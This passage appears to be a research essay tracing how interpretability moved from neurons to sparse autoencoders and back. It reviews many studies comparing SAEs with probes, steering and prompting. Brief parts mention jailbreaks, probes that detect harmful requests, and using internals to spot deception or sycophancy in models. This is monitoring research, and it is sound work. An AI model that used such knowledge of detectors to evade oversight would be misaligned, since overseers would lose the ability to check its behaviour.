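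Part of the change comes from asking a different question. Bricken and colleagues asked whether a rater could find a common thread in the texts that activate a neuron. Tigges and colleagues study the neuron's role in the network first and treat the similarity of those texts as secondary. By that standard the John neuron is clean, although it still fires on unrelated inputs, as people said in 2023. Running the new agents on GPT-2 and Anthropic's one-layer model would help separate these causes. If most neurons in those models turned out to be readable, the researchers of 2023 had poor tools; otherwise, they were right about the models they had.

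### Objections

Several researchers were unconvinced by the essay. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their comments, which MIT Technology Review obtained or quoted when it covered the debate on 19 October. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

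The companion paper, which came out three weeks later, answers part of Potts's complaint because it reports measurements, not just a hunch. It does less to answer Hilton's, because even if 90% of neurons have one main function, someone who knows all those functions may still not know how the neurons together produce an argument or a plan.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, gives an idea of how many neurons that could involve. The group repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models, by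 between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

These totals are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found. A circuit that keeps the overall loss low has to preserve everything that goes into the model's predictions, while a grammar circuit only has to preserve the choice between two verb forms. Neurons may therefore work much better for answering narrow questions about a model than for explaining it completely.

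inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out a block of neurons that the model uses for every token. Counting that block, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. The group has not yet checked whether this is true of the model that Goodfire tested.

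*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another objection, arguing that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the prompts and documents used to reach them. The post proposes trying gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It reports no experiments, but the 2021 finding about datasets makes the concern serious. Explanations that work on ordinary text but not on jailbreaks would fail in the cases that matter most for safety.

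Clean neurons are also compatible with superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) thinks that superposition among the neurons would cause too much interference, but expects something like it in the residual stream, where much more compression is needed. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors have to overlap.

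### Leaving neurons, and coming back

Much of the argument that networks tangle their concepts rested on one neuron and one circuit, both from the same image network. Cammarata writes that the canonical evidence convinced much of the field, including him. That doesn't sound like an information cascade, in which he would have followed others despite private doubts. He did have a rival idea, recursive generalization, which first appeared in what he calls a "forgotten subsection" of the 2021 paper with Goh, but he hadn't yet watched neurons grow during training.

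Researchers had better evidence for giving up on neurons than for the theory that explained why they should. Two laboratories had tried to interpret neurons in language models and mostly failed, so a researcher who saw those results in 2023 and tried SAEs was responding sensibly to shared evidence. But the evidence didn't justify treating the failure as permanent. It also took six years for one of the people who had found the best-known image examples to announce that those examples were mistaken.

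Work on neurons never stopped entirely. Tigges and colleagues cite neuron studies from 2021, 2022 and 2024, and several from 2025 and 2026. This is the kind of continued testing that a field needs, according to Zollman's model, and it is one reason interpretability could correct itself.

The return to neurons has some features of a rush. *Media Monitor* mentions one researcher who called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another who called it the most important AI paper of the year, both before the companion paper existed. Arora and colleagues had released a better-controlled comparison eleven months earlier, but the essay, written by a well-known insider, set off the wide public debate. However, the essay also made a much broader claim and revisited examples that everyone in the field knew.

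Other evidence suggests that researchers are judging for themselves. Shone and Dunlap published their two studies less than six weeks after the essay, so they had probably begun them before it appeared. inneratom-ai challenged the companion paper within three weeks and is preparing a test of the 90% estimate. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* records that the company retired its SAE demonstration in February 2026, but its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts in Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will win. He expects neurons to be workable in MLP blocks but thinks the residual stream and attention layers will need other methods. If researchers also stop using SAEs on the residual stream, they will be going beyond what the neuron studies have tested.

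## The written record of how sparse autoencoders became the default

Several of the best-known groups that gave up on studying neurons around 2023 chose to study the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. Their papers, forum posts and progress reports carry dates, so we can work out what each group knew about the method when it committed to it, and which comparisons nobody had yet made.

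### Early versions that started no wave

The ideas behind SAEs are decades old. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the brain's visual system represents each image with a few active cells out of a large set. K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, learns a dictionary of patterns from data. It alternates between picking the few patterns that best rebuild each example and adjusting the patterns to suit those choices. Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes described a sparse autoencoder, which does a similar job with an ordinary neural network. The 2017 paper "SPINE" built on Ng's notes to make word embeddings easier to interpret.

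In 2021 Olshausen and Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in AI, co-authored a study that applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a transformer. It didn't lead to much similar work either, so a lack of famous supporters doesn't explain why none of this caught on.

The timing suggests that researchers lacked a problem for the method to solve. Until Elhage and colleagues published "Toy Models of Superposition" in September 2022, few people had a strong reason to think that a network's concepts outnumbered its neurons. The paper proposed dictionary learning as one of three possible remedies for this superposition, and the SAE reports that followed all start from the same problem. Labour was probably another obstacle, because a dictionary with thousands of entries is of little use if a person has to study each one. Researchers did not begin using language models to write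 and test the descriptions until 2023.

### From artificial data to language models

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, posted an interim report on an AI safety forum, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations by adding together a few directions at a time from a known set, which had twice as many directions as dimensions. They then trained an SAE on the sums. Because they knew the true directions g, they could check the learned directions d:

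score = the average, over all g, of the highest cosine similarity between g and any d

Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely across sparsity penalties that differed by a factor of nearly ten, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. The team was slightly surprised, because an SAE could have rebuilt the sums accurately from the wrong directions.

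The results for a small language model were much less clear. Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so the Conjecture team used indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same features, which they often didn't. The team could not tell whether the SAE had found anything real, and warned that applying the method to the largest models might cost more than training them. They had compared the SAE with only one alternative, a close variant that adds noise during training.

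Other researchers, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, reproduced the artificial-data result before the two 2023 papers appeared. Those papers agreed, but their teams were connected. Sharkey supervised the project by Cunningham and colleagues, and Bricken had commented on the Conjecture report.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the broader set of comparisons. They studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mostly in the residual stream. They scored each feature as OpenAI had scored neurons, by how well a written description predicted its activations on new text. They applied the same test to random directions, principal components, the individual numbers in the residual stream, and the output of independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically independent signals.

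SAE features did much better than all of these in the early layers. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M they did about as well as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. The comparison with individual numbers in the residual stream was weak evidence that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons, because those numbers are not neurons and were no easier to interpret than random directions. In an appendix, the team also tried SAEs on the neurons' own activations. Many of the resulting features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never activated.

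Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons in their one-layer model by having one team member rate both without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12 on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron scored 0. They also asked Anthropic's model Claude to use its own description of each feature or neuron to identify the words that the feature or neuron makes more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

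They also ran a randomization test, shuffling the model's weights and training a new SAE on the result. Most of the features they could interpret responded to a single token, and the rest looked arbitrary. They judged the features by eye, though, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported that automatic scores were similar for random and trained models.

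Neel Nanda, who was not on the team, trained his own SAE on another one-layer model and reported that the core results seemed to hold. He also released two trained SAEs and a tutorial. A newcomer could join in with little compute, since Cunningham and colleagues trained an SAE in less than an hour on one graphics processor.

By October 2023 there was decent evidence that SAEs found directions people could interpret, at least in small models. Neither team had tested whether an SAE was better than a probe at detecting a concept, or better than prompting at changing a model's behaviour.

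The early adopters were open about their doubts. In a later review of the Conjecture report, Sharkey expected SAEs to be a central method for the foreseeable future, but thought they probably didn't find the features that matter most to the network. He also suspected that the sparsity penalty makes SAEs underestimate how strongly a feature is present. A reader checked this with an SAE that has one feature and has to rebuild the number 2. If its output is x, the loss is

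(2 − x)² + x

which is smallest at x = 1.5, not 2. Such openness counts against an information cascade.

### Three laboratories commit

Bricken and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that much of mechanistic interpretability would now depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", the sort that large AI companies are good at. Anthropic made scaling SAEs a major priority. In its April 2024 update, the company's interpretability team reported having 17 people and estimated that the field had about 50 full-time jobs.

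In the same update, Jack Lindsey described a control experiment on a four-layer model. He removed or doubled one SAE feature at a time, measured how much worse the model's predictions became, and compared this with the effect of other changes to the activations, including random ones. The preliminary results suggested that the model was unusually sensitive to the SAE's directions. Tom Henighan also wrote in the update that the superposition hypothesis might well turn out to be false. He thought it could still be useful, just as the mistaken theory that heat is a fluid had been useful in the study of steam engines.

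On 19 April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. In early work, the team used SAEs to analyse directions that other researchers had already used for steering. Directions built from SAE features sometimes steered better than the originals, but in other cases the team struggled to build good ones. The team followed Anthropic's choice of method but tested several of Anthropic's training tips for itself. It kept one, and found that another worked worse than the older technique until modified.

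In June 2024, OpenAI researchers reported training an SAE with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4 (Gao et al., 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). Instead of using a sparsity penalty, they kept only the k largest entries of h for each input, an idea from 2013. They also looked for better ways to judge an SAE, such as checking whether it recovered features they expected to find and whether a short explanation could predict when a feature would activate. Most of these measures help researchers choose between SAEs, but not between an SAE and another method.

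Comparisons were often limited to SAEs. When Google DeepMind's team introduced an improved SAE design in 2024, it gave the older design a 50% larger dictionary so that both used the same training compute. The comparison was careful, but it too included only SAEs.

### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did.

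One of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activated on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, even though the team had trained the SAE only on text. To test what the feature did, the researchers held its activation at a fixed value c while the model ran:

x_new = x + (c − h_i)d_i

Here h_i is the feature's normal activation and d_i is its direction. With c at ten times the highest observed activation, the model began describing itself as the bridge. Two days later Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude altered in this way.

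Another feature responded to many kinds of error in code. When the researchers raised its activation, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it far below zero, the model responded as if a real bug were absent, and with a slightly different prompt it rewrote the code without the bug. These experiments are good evidence that the directions affect the model roughly as their labels suggest.

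Templeton and colleagues also compared features with neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Claude 3 Opus then wrote explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the explanations of features predicted activations better than the explanations of neurons did. The second comparison, done in 2024, depended on what an AI model could explain at the time, as the 2023 studies of neurons had.

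The researchers were less sure whether a feature reliably activates whenever its concept is present. They had no rigorous way to measure this reliability, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. They also wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features captured the model's computations.

### Warnings at the time

In *EIS XIII*, published the day the paper came out, Casper (2024) complained that high-profile work of this kind consisted of "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". He pointed out that there were already many established ways to edit or steer a model, and that Anthropic had not shown that SAEs could compete with them. He wanted researchers to choose a list of changes in advance and then test whether SAEs could make them. Casper didn't consider SAE research misguided, but he had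 begun to wonder whether Anthropic's programme was more about looking safe than being safe.

Two weeks earlier he had given probabilities for ten things that the paper might achieve. By his count it achieved three, all of which he had thought more likely than not. He scored the paper by adding 1 − p for each success and subtracting p for each failure, and got −0.74. His ten probabilities therefore added up to 3.74, so the paper fell short of his expectations by less than one achievement. His stronger point was that the missing achievements included finding and removing a harmful behaviour as effectively as competing methods could.

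Readers of Casper's post disagreed about how much this mattered. One defended Anthropic, arguing that outsiders could run the missing comparisons themselves but could not run the scaling experiment. Another agreed with Casper that the paper had almost no comparisons with other methods, and said the team could easily have tested whether changing its sycophancy feature altered the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark. The same reader looked through examples for a feature about dangerous AI and found that some highly relevant passages barely activated it.

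The researcher Lucius Bushnaq gave a different warning later in 2024. An SAE's output is only an approximation of the real activations, so putting it back into the model makes the model's predictions worse. Many papers reported the damage as

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_none − L_model)

where L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the SAE's output in place of the real activations, and L_none is its loss with those activations set to zero. Zeroing the whole residual stream reduces the model to little better than guessing, so the denominator is huge and almost any SAE gets a high score.

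Results from Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem. Using an SAE's output in one layer of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which means that it became as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens rather than 25. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it rose from 3.22 to 3.69. Guessing at random among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. If L_none were that high, the SAE would recover

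1 − 0.47 / 7.6 ≈ 94%

of the loss, although the model had become much worse. The figure of 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported is less flattering, because they zeroed only one MLP layer. They also told readers to take it with a large pinch of salt.

Bushnaq preferred to measure an SAE by the compute needed to train an ordinary model that predicts equally badly. The best SAE he knew of by this measure was OpenAI's. With its output inserted, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, a result that *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) also cites. He guessed that most SAEs were at 1% to 10% or worse, even for a single layer. People who replied mostly accepted the problem. One thought that SAEs might still be useful and that researchers should judge them by their performance on practical tasks.

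On 5 August 2024, Chris Potts of Stanford University wrote publicly that the convergence on SAEs seemed premature, because they had no record of success that would justify concentrating on them and excluding other options. Looking back in 2026, he says people identified the whole field with SAEs from 23 May 2024, the day of the public Golden Gate demonstration, to 26 March 2025. He remembers junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach.

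Potts accepts that a strong theoretical argument could have justified a large investment before much evidence existed, but he considers the argument for SAEs shaky. One of his reasons is that the training objective doesn't pick out a unique set of features. A dictionary that contains the direction d once, with an activation of 1, gives the same reconstruction and the same sparsity penalty as one that contains d twice, with activations of ½ and ½. The features also change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and more in a larger one. They interpreted the extra features as a more detailed breakdown of the same thing. That may be right, but it makes it harder to say that a model has a definite list of features that an SAE could recover in full.

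Potts has a stake, since his group develops rival methods and helped build a benchmark on which SAEs later did badly. But he gave his warning before the benchmark came out, so it wasn't hindsight. His claim that the Golden Gate demonstration led the whole field to go all in on SAEs is less secure, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind had committed to them by April, and OpenAI published its own large study too soon after the demonstration to have started it in response. The demonstration could still have drawn in students and smaller groups.

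### Whether comparisons came first

The best defence of adopting SAEs is that researchers had a stated problem and few ways to attack it. If superposition was real, principal components couldn't find enough directions, and probes could find only concepts someone had already thought of. SAEs avoided both limits and could be scaled, and Bricken and colleagues had tried other remedies before settling on them. Nobody could know whether SAEs would work on a large model until a large company paid to try them.

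This defence works well for exploration. Before the three laboratories committed to SAEs, two teams had compared them with other ways of finding interpretable directions, and SAEs had mostly done better. The comparisons had flaws, but for this use the first sign of herding, commitment before a fair comparison, is mostly absent.

The defence is much weaker for detection and steering. Google DeepMind had reported mixed results on steering, but systematic comparisons appeared only in early 2025, after the period of greatest enthusiasm had begun. The expense of scaling doesn't justify this delay, because in 2023 anyone with a small open model could have compared an SAE feature with a probe, or with a steering direction made from the average activations on two sets of texts.

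Part of the trouble may have been that people drew a conclusion from the Golden Gate demonstration that it wasn't designed to support. Templeton and colleagues used steering to check whether a feature's label was right. A suitable control for that is another direction of similar size, as in Lindsey's experiment. A user could get the same behaviour by asking Claude to pretend to be a bridge, which matters a great deal to someone choosing a steering method but doesn't affect the check on the label.

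It is harder to say how many people committed too early. Potts describes a field that had converged by mid-2024, but only 19 of the 138 SAE studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues selected for their review date from 2023 or 2024. Most of the published work therefore came out after the first systematic comparisons, although some of those projects must have started before them. The first sign of herding shows more clearly in what the leading laboratories and their admirers expected SAEs to be good for than in how many people had built something with them.

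## Controlled comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

In January 2025, researchers began publishing systematic comparisons of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with probes and prompts, and tests of the scores that had made SAEs look good. They used only open language models with at most 9 billion parameters.

### Quality scores and random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked the usual quality scores for SAEs with a randomization test like the 2018 tests of saliency maps. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

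Researchers trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models in which they had replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same average and spread. As a control, they fed trained models fresh noise in place of each token, so the input differed each time the same token appeared.

A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, based on the text that activated them. To test each description, a language model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in an example were the ones where the feature had been active. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

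In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The SAEs also often rebuilt the activations of both versions with similar accuracy. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which may explain why Bricken and colleagues saw a clear difference in their one-layer model.

A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it still passes on patterns in its input. If the same token always enters as the same vector, an SAE can learn a feature that fires only on that token. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

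H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

Here p_t is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature that fires on only one token has H = 0, and one that fires equally on eight has H = ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, H rose from the early layers to the late ones, as expected if later features are more abstract. In randomized models, it generally stayed low. The SAE features from trained networks were therefore different, but the usual scores didn't show the difference.

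Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data, as the Conjecture team had in 2022, but made the problem much harder. They used 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 directions per dimension instead of 2, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the directions. One design came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, the TopK design that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is probably true in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, almost all of them common. That is a serious weakness if the concept someone needs to find,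 such as a particular kind of deception, is rare.

The team then turned to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions:

- a random decoder, in which the features' directions stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, could learn
- a random encoder, in which only the decoder and the activation thresholds could learn
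- a restricted decoder, whose directions could move from their random starting values as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start.

The best of these nearly matched ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

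The restricted decoder produced the best editing scores, but it is a poor stand-in for an SAE that has learned nothing, because training can still change its directions substantially. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream.

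Ordinary SAEs clearly beat versions with a fully random encoder or decoder on two of the tests. They accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations, compared with 58% for a random decoder and 60% for a random encoder, and they scored 0.72–0.74 on editing, compared with 0.57–0.63. The gap was much smaller on detection. Detection depends on the encoder, so the random encoder is the relevant baseline, and in one comparison it scored 0.65 while ordinary SAEs scored 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

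Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Researchers also have difficulty evaluating SAEs on image networks. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the automatic description score to images and checked it against people's judgements. The usual measures, such as reconstruction error and the overlap between features, did not correlate with that score or with one another.

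### Detecting known concepts

Testing whether SAEs help with a practical task avoids some of the trouble with quality scores. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained ordinary probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they ran the same activations through a public SAE, picked the features whose averages differed most between the two classes (usually 16 or 128), and trained a classifier on those features.

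The researchers tested what SAE probes would add to five ordinary kinds of classifier. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of data and scored it on another, first without SAE probes and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score on the second set.

SAEs gave no average improvement with training sets as small as two examples, classes split 5 to 95, or wrong labels on up to half the examples. They had seemed more likely to help with such poor data, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features has fewer ways to go wrong. SAEs often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French.

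Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how a weak baseline could make SAEs look better. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage on one dataset for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni's team used SAE features this way but limited the ordinary probes to the last token, the SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

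Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task with an obvious safety use, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless requests to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only for the text to be put in capital letters. The test requests used jailbreaks and innocent changes that had not appeared in training.

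An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single SAE feature did worse, even after the team retrained the SAEs on chat conversations. Classifiers that used five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar requests but, contrary to the team's prediction, lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones.

The SAE lost some of the relevant information. A probe trained on its reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.002 lower on familiar test requests but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

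The experiment was somewhat unfair to SAEs. The baseline scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement, and SAEs had helped make it that good. The team had learned from an SAE feature for question marks that only the harmless training requests contained questions. They removed this and other accidental clues before the comparison so that the ordinary probe couldn't learn to rely on them. But they suspected they would eventually have found the same clues with simpler methods.

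Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few concepts that people would recognise, rather than testing SAEs in particular. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalize much better than an ordinary probe. The disappointing result would then count against interpretability more generally, on a task where he saw little reason to expect it to help.

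Neel Nanda of DeepMind replied that he would have been happy if SAEs had come close to the probe, but the gap suggested they had not found the right concept. He said this experiment was only one of several reasons he had changed his mind. The team had also come to doubt that even an ideal SAE should win on this task, so Marks was right to question the prediction. But the drop in the reconstruction test doesn't depend on that prediction. It shows that these SAEs discarded information that an ordinary probe could use.

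Marks thinks a fair test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. Kantamneni's team had tried something similar by having a language model rank features by their relevance to the task. Removing the lower-ranked features raised scores on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the SAE probes' scores had dropped when the probes moved to that data. Marks's example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. He and his colleagues removed the gender features without needing any examples that separated gender from profession, but he accepts that simply deleting gendered words also works well.

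### Steering, and the reply to AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from existing automatic labels for SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote texts with and without it, including 144 for training.

To judge steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was

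score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any of the three ratings was zero. A fluent speech about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignored the user's question would therefore score nothing.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
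| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Bad labels caused much of the SAEs' poor performance at detection. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the training examples instead of the labels, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but this was hardly better than counting words.

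Choosing SAE features with the training examples didn't improve steering. But SAEs steered better than linear probes, even though the probes were among the best at detecting concepts. A direction that detects a concept very well can therefore be nearly useless for producing it. Every method that added a direction to the activations steered badly except ReFT-r1, so the steering results count against this whole approach more than against SAEs in particular.

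Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They relabelled the features of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where people tag posts by topic. If a feature was often active in posts tagged "baseball" but rarely in others, they labelled it "baseball". They kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

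On several of the websites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. In their full title, Jørgensen and Hansen claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The SAEs did outperform the difference between average activations, judging by that method's AxBench scores, but they did not beat prompting, which is even simpler.

The comparison with LoRA isn't quite like for like, because Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA's scores from AxBench and didn't run it on their new concepts. Prompting scored better on the new concepts than on the old ones, so the new ones may have been easier. They also started with features that closely matched a topic, while most users start with a concept, and the SAE may not have a feature for it. Their results are good evidence that some SAE features steer much better than AxBench suggested, but not that searching an SAE is a good way to steer towards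 a given concept.

They also do not recommend feature steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for checking whether a feature's label is right, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

### Whether there is one right set of features

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the true list of a model's concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that such a list would have to be unique and complete, and that its features could not be combinations of simpler ones.

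To test for completeness, they compared GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carried information that SAE had been missing, and if it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information already there. They found many features of both kinds, and the first kind showed that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

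To find out whether features were combinations of simpler ones, they trained a second SAE on the directions the first had learned. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Training encourages such combinations. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. An SAE with a feature for each represents a blue square with two activations of 1, so the usual sparsity penalty is 2λ. An SAE with a single "blue square" feature needs only one activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger SAE has room for all nine combinations and gets a lower penalty if it learns them. Making an SAE bigger can therefore move its features further from the basic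 concepts.

Leask and colleagues were unsure whether a model has a true list of concepts. They advised researchers either to look for another way to find such a list or to try SAEs of several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

### Discovering unknown concepts

By the middle of 2025, SAEs had failed to beat simple methods in several careful tests, yet researchers were still reporting interesting findings with them. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, first released in June 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) suggest that these results are compatible because the tasks differed. Researchers specified the concept in advance when they tested detection and steering, whereas in the more successful studies they were trying to find out which concept mattered.

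For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on a headline. Unlike a probe, an SAE can produce a list of concepts that appear in headlines, and the researcher can then check which of them predict clicks. Other researchers have used related methods to find out which concepts a language model represents as it adds two numbers or writes a poem. Peng and colleagues also explain that probes should do better at detection because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original activations, and usually contains less.

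This is a sensible distinction, but claims about discovery also need baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through an SAE feature that many labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, seemed to be wrong. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels they checked. They also used SAE features to discover that AI-written texts in another dataset were more likely than human-written ones to end with a full stop. They then found that they could find both problems with an ordinary classifier.

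By then, though, they knew what they were looking for. A fairer test would give two groups of people the same datasets, but only one group an SAE, and count the real faults each group found in the same amount of time.

Evidence from another kind of discovery is also mixed. In an auditing exercise that Marks and his colleagues designed, searching text by meaning was a good baseline for SAE methods. Another participant in the discussion of DeepMind's results thought SAEs could still suggest hypotheses, but doubted they did this better than methods that don't need access to a model's internals.

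Marks thinks discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the likely value of interpretability. He expects more value from overseeing a model's thinking when nobody can collect data that isolates the part they care about. For instance, it may be hard to find examples that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what people want to hear. Ordinary probes have trouble here because they need such examples for training. The main detection tests don't cover this use because they came with labelled examples.

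### The wider statistical criticism

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats these problems as part of a wider pattern that also affects saliency maps, probes and studies of circuits. Its title refers to a brain scan in which a dead fish appeared to respond to human emotions. The paper's own demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The model reads 300 sentences from film reviews, and a search through its layers finds components that correlate, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether a review is favourable.

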